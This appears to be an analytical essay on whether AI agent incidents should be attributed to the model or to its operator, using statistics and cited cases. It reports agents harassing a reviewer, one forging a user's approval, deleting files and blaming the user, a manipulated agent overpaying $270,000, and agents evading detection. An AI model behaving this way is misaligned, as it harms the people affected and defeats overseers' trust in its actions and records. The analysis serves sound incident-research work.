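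Error rates that change over time can create a false trend. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* shows that the share of incidents attributed to humans has risen every year since 2021. The spread of deepfake scams may explain much of this. But suppose the true share of autonomous cases stays at 7 per cent while journalists get better at finding operators, so that specificity rises from 0.90 to 0.95. The observed share of autonomous cases then falls from 15 to about 10 per cent, and AI systems appear to act alone less often although nothing about them has changed.

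The formula corrects only the labels. It can't account for incidents that nobody reported, or for operators who publish only their most alarming drafts. It also gives a share of reports, and estimating a propensity requires the number of runs. If the 1,000 reports came from a million runs, the analyst's labels would give 150 autonomous incidents per million runs instead of the corrected 71. A company that used the first number in a risk assessment would overstate the model's propensity by a factor of about two.

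### The wrong repair

Over-attribution also leads people to try to fix the model. Pilchard's readers concluded that the model resented being switched off, and a developer who believed them might train it to avoid the subject. But the operator had added the resentment by hand, and could add it to any draft the next day. Users with a good reason to ask about shutdown would get worse answers, and the company might record the problem as solved.

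Attributing too little of the behaviour to the model leaves a faulty model in use. Suppose 1,000 operators each run an agent that has ten proposals rejected every month, and the model posts an attack on a reviewer after one rejection in 5,000. That produces about two attacks a month. If GitHub treats each attack as misuse and bans the operator, 998 operators remain after the first month, and the expected number of attacks falls only to 1.996 a month. Retraining the model to halve the rate would prevent one attack a month. If the operators had ordered the attacks themselves, bans would have been better, since retraining might not have stopped them from writing the posts by hand.

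A log can also lead to under-attribution. In one case that Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe, Claude wrote a message approving its own work, as if it came from the user. It then deployed a website, which involved deleting files, and when the user objected, it blamed the user for the approval. Anyone reading the log quickly would have seen what looked like human consent. An investigator would need to know which program or person entered each line, and not every log stores that.

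*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and concluded that having an identifiable responsible party does not necessarily increase accountability. Whether anyone responded depended heavily on who had built the system, who was harmed and how badly. An investigator who names the operator therefore can't assume that anyone will put things right, and may have made it easier for the model's developer to do nothing.

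### Whether the degree of autonomy matters

Shambaugh argues that it isn't important who started the attack on him or exactly how it happened, because the case showed that personalised harassment is now cheap to produce, hard to trace and effective. He adds that if an agent can drift into such behaviour by editing its own persona file, somebody could easily cause it on purpose. He thinks exactly how autonomous the agent was interests safety researchers but "doesn't change what this means for the rest of us".

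He is right about the harm, because employers who searched for his name would have found the same accusations whether a model or a person had thought of them. Most defences don't depend on the cause either, so a maintainer would gain nothing by waiting for proof of autonomy before using them. A project can require a known human contact for each contribution, save copies of what an agent posts and agree with its host on how to report abuse.

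Deterrence is a partial exception. One of Shambaugh's readers suggested charging AI agents $100 in bitcoin for each contribution, to make their owners think twice about running them. Another wondered whether a very determined agent would extort the money from strangers. The fee works if an operator is watching the cost, and it might still discourage people from leaving an agent unattended. An agent that is already running may not respond to the threat of a fee or a lawsuit as a person would.

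The argument is weaker when used to predict future attacks. As Shambaugh says, an operator who wants an attack can probably get one from a model that attacks unprompted. But a model that attacks on command may never attack unprompted. Unprompted attacks should increase with the number of agents and the number of rejections they receive, whereas ordered attacks should increase with the number of people who want to hurt someone and know how to use an agent to do it.

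Suppose there are two attacks a month, and the number of agents then grows tenfold while the number of malicious operators stays the same. We should expect twenty attacks a month if the agents act unprompted, but still two if operators order the attacks. Someone who puts 75 per cent on the first explanation, as Shambaugh does for his own case, and the rest on the second should expect 15.5. Cheap agents may well lead to more malicious operators too, which would narrow the gap between the two forecasts. A project deciding how many moderators to recruit would still want to know which explanation is right.

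Autonomy also matters for choosing a remedy, because a fix aimed at the wrong party may prevent very little. It matters less for compensation, at least in California, where the target of an attack could sue the operator whether or not the operator had ordered it. But an operator who had ordered the attack would find it much harder to argue that it was unforeseeable.

Autonomy is a practical question for the people Shambaugh calls "the rest of us", who include maintainers who want to know whether to expect more attacks and lawmakers who have to decide whom to regulate.

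### Recording a probability

A database could record the probability of each explanation instead of a single label. For MJ Rathbun, an editor could enter the odds that Shambaugh gave his three explanations. The entry would also need a date and the name of whoever made the estimate, since the odds could change quickly if a log leaked.

Labelling each incident with its most likely cause can distort the total. If a hundred incidents were each 75 per cent likely to be autonomous, an editor who labelled them this way would report a hundred autonomous incidents. Adding the probabilities gives an expected total of 75, so the labels overstate the total by a third, even though each label is the best guess for its incident.

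Adding up the probabilities that incidents were autonomous does not remove errors that the estimates share. If every editor believes operators who deny involvement, and half of those operators are lying, all of the probabilities and their total will be too high. To detect such errors, the people who run the databases would have to compare their estimates with cases whose cause is later established. If the estimates are accurate, about thirty of forty incidents rated at 75 per cent should turn out to be autonomous. These cases may not be typical, though, since logs are more likely to be disclosed when there is a lawsuit.

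According to the *June 2025 Update of AI Incident Tracker* (2025), the MIT tracker already lists several possible causes for each incident, along with ambiguities and alternative interpretations. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also shows a confidence level for each classification, but this covers only whether the language model chose the right category for the reports it read. The level can be 95 per cent for a classification that a newspaper report blames the AI, even if the journalist didn't know what the operator did.

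*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, grades 44 cases on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task and on what it did to avoid detection. It found both to some degree in 25 cases, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. A third scale, for human involvement, would fit this format well, with a range wherever the evidence doesn't support a single grade.

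A precise-looking number can also mislead. An editor who has read two news stories has little basis for choosing between 60 and 80 per cent, and might do better to write "probably autonomous, no logs". Even a rough range would be more informative than "allegedly", because readers would learn from it what the doubt is about.

### The person and the model together

Some incidents have no single cause whose probability can be estimated. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe an AI agent that controlled the funds of a cryptocurrency project. A stranger asked it for 4 SOL, a small amount of another cryptocurrency, and talked it into paying. The agent instead sent 5.2 per cent of the project's token supply, worth about $270,000, and the token's price fell by 60 per cent. The stranger's manipulation explains why the agent paid anything, but not why it sent an amount the stranger never asked for.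 Classifying the incident as only "misuse" or only "malfunction" would leave out one of its causes.

For such cases, it makes more sense to estimate the risk of a model combined with a way of using it. The persona file matters because an operator can write a provocative one without intending harm. Shambaugh was struck most by how ordinary MJ Rathbun's file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people normally use to get round a model's safeguards. Many other operators could write something similar.

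Suppose two models attack reviewers at these rates per 10,000 rejections:

| | Default persona file | Combative persona file |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1 | 40 |
| Model Y | 1 | 5 |

A developer who tests only the default file will find no difference between X and Y. If 5 per cent of operators use a combative file, X averages about 3 attacks per 10,000 rejections and Y about 1.2. If that share rises to 20 per cent, X rises to 8.8 and Y only to 1.8. It would be misleading to blame the extra attacks on the operators alone, because the same operators would cause far fewer with Y. The model isn't the whole explanation either, since X behaves as well as Y with the default file.

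Each party can act on rates like these. X's developer can train it to stay polite even when given a combative file, the makers of agent software can warn operators about such files, and a forum can ask which model and file an agent uses. In the cryptocurrency case, a limit on payment size would have prevented most of the loss without anyone having to decide whether the stranger or the agent was more to blame.
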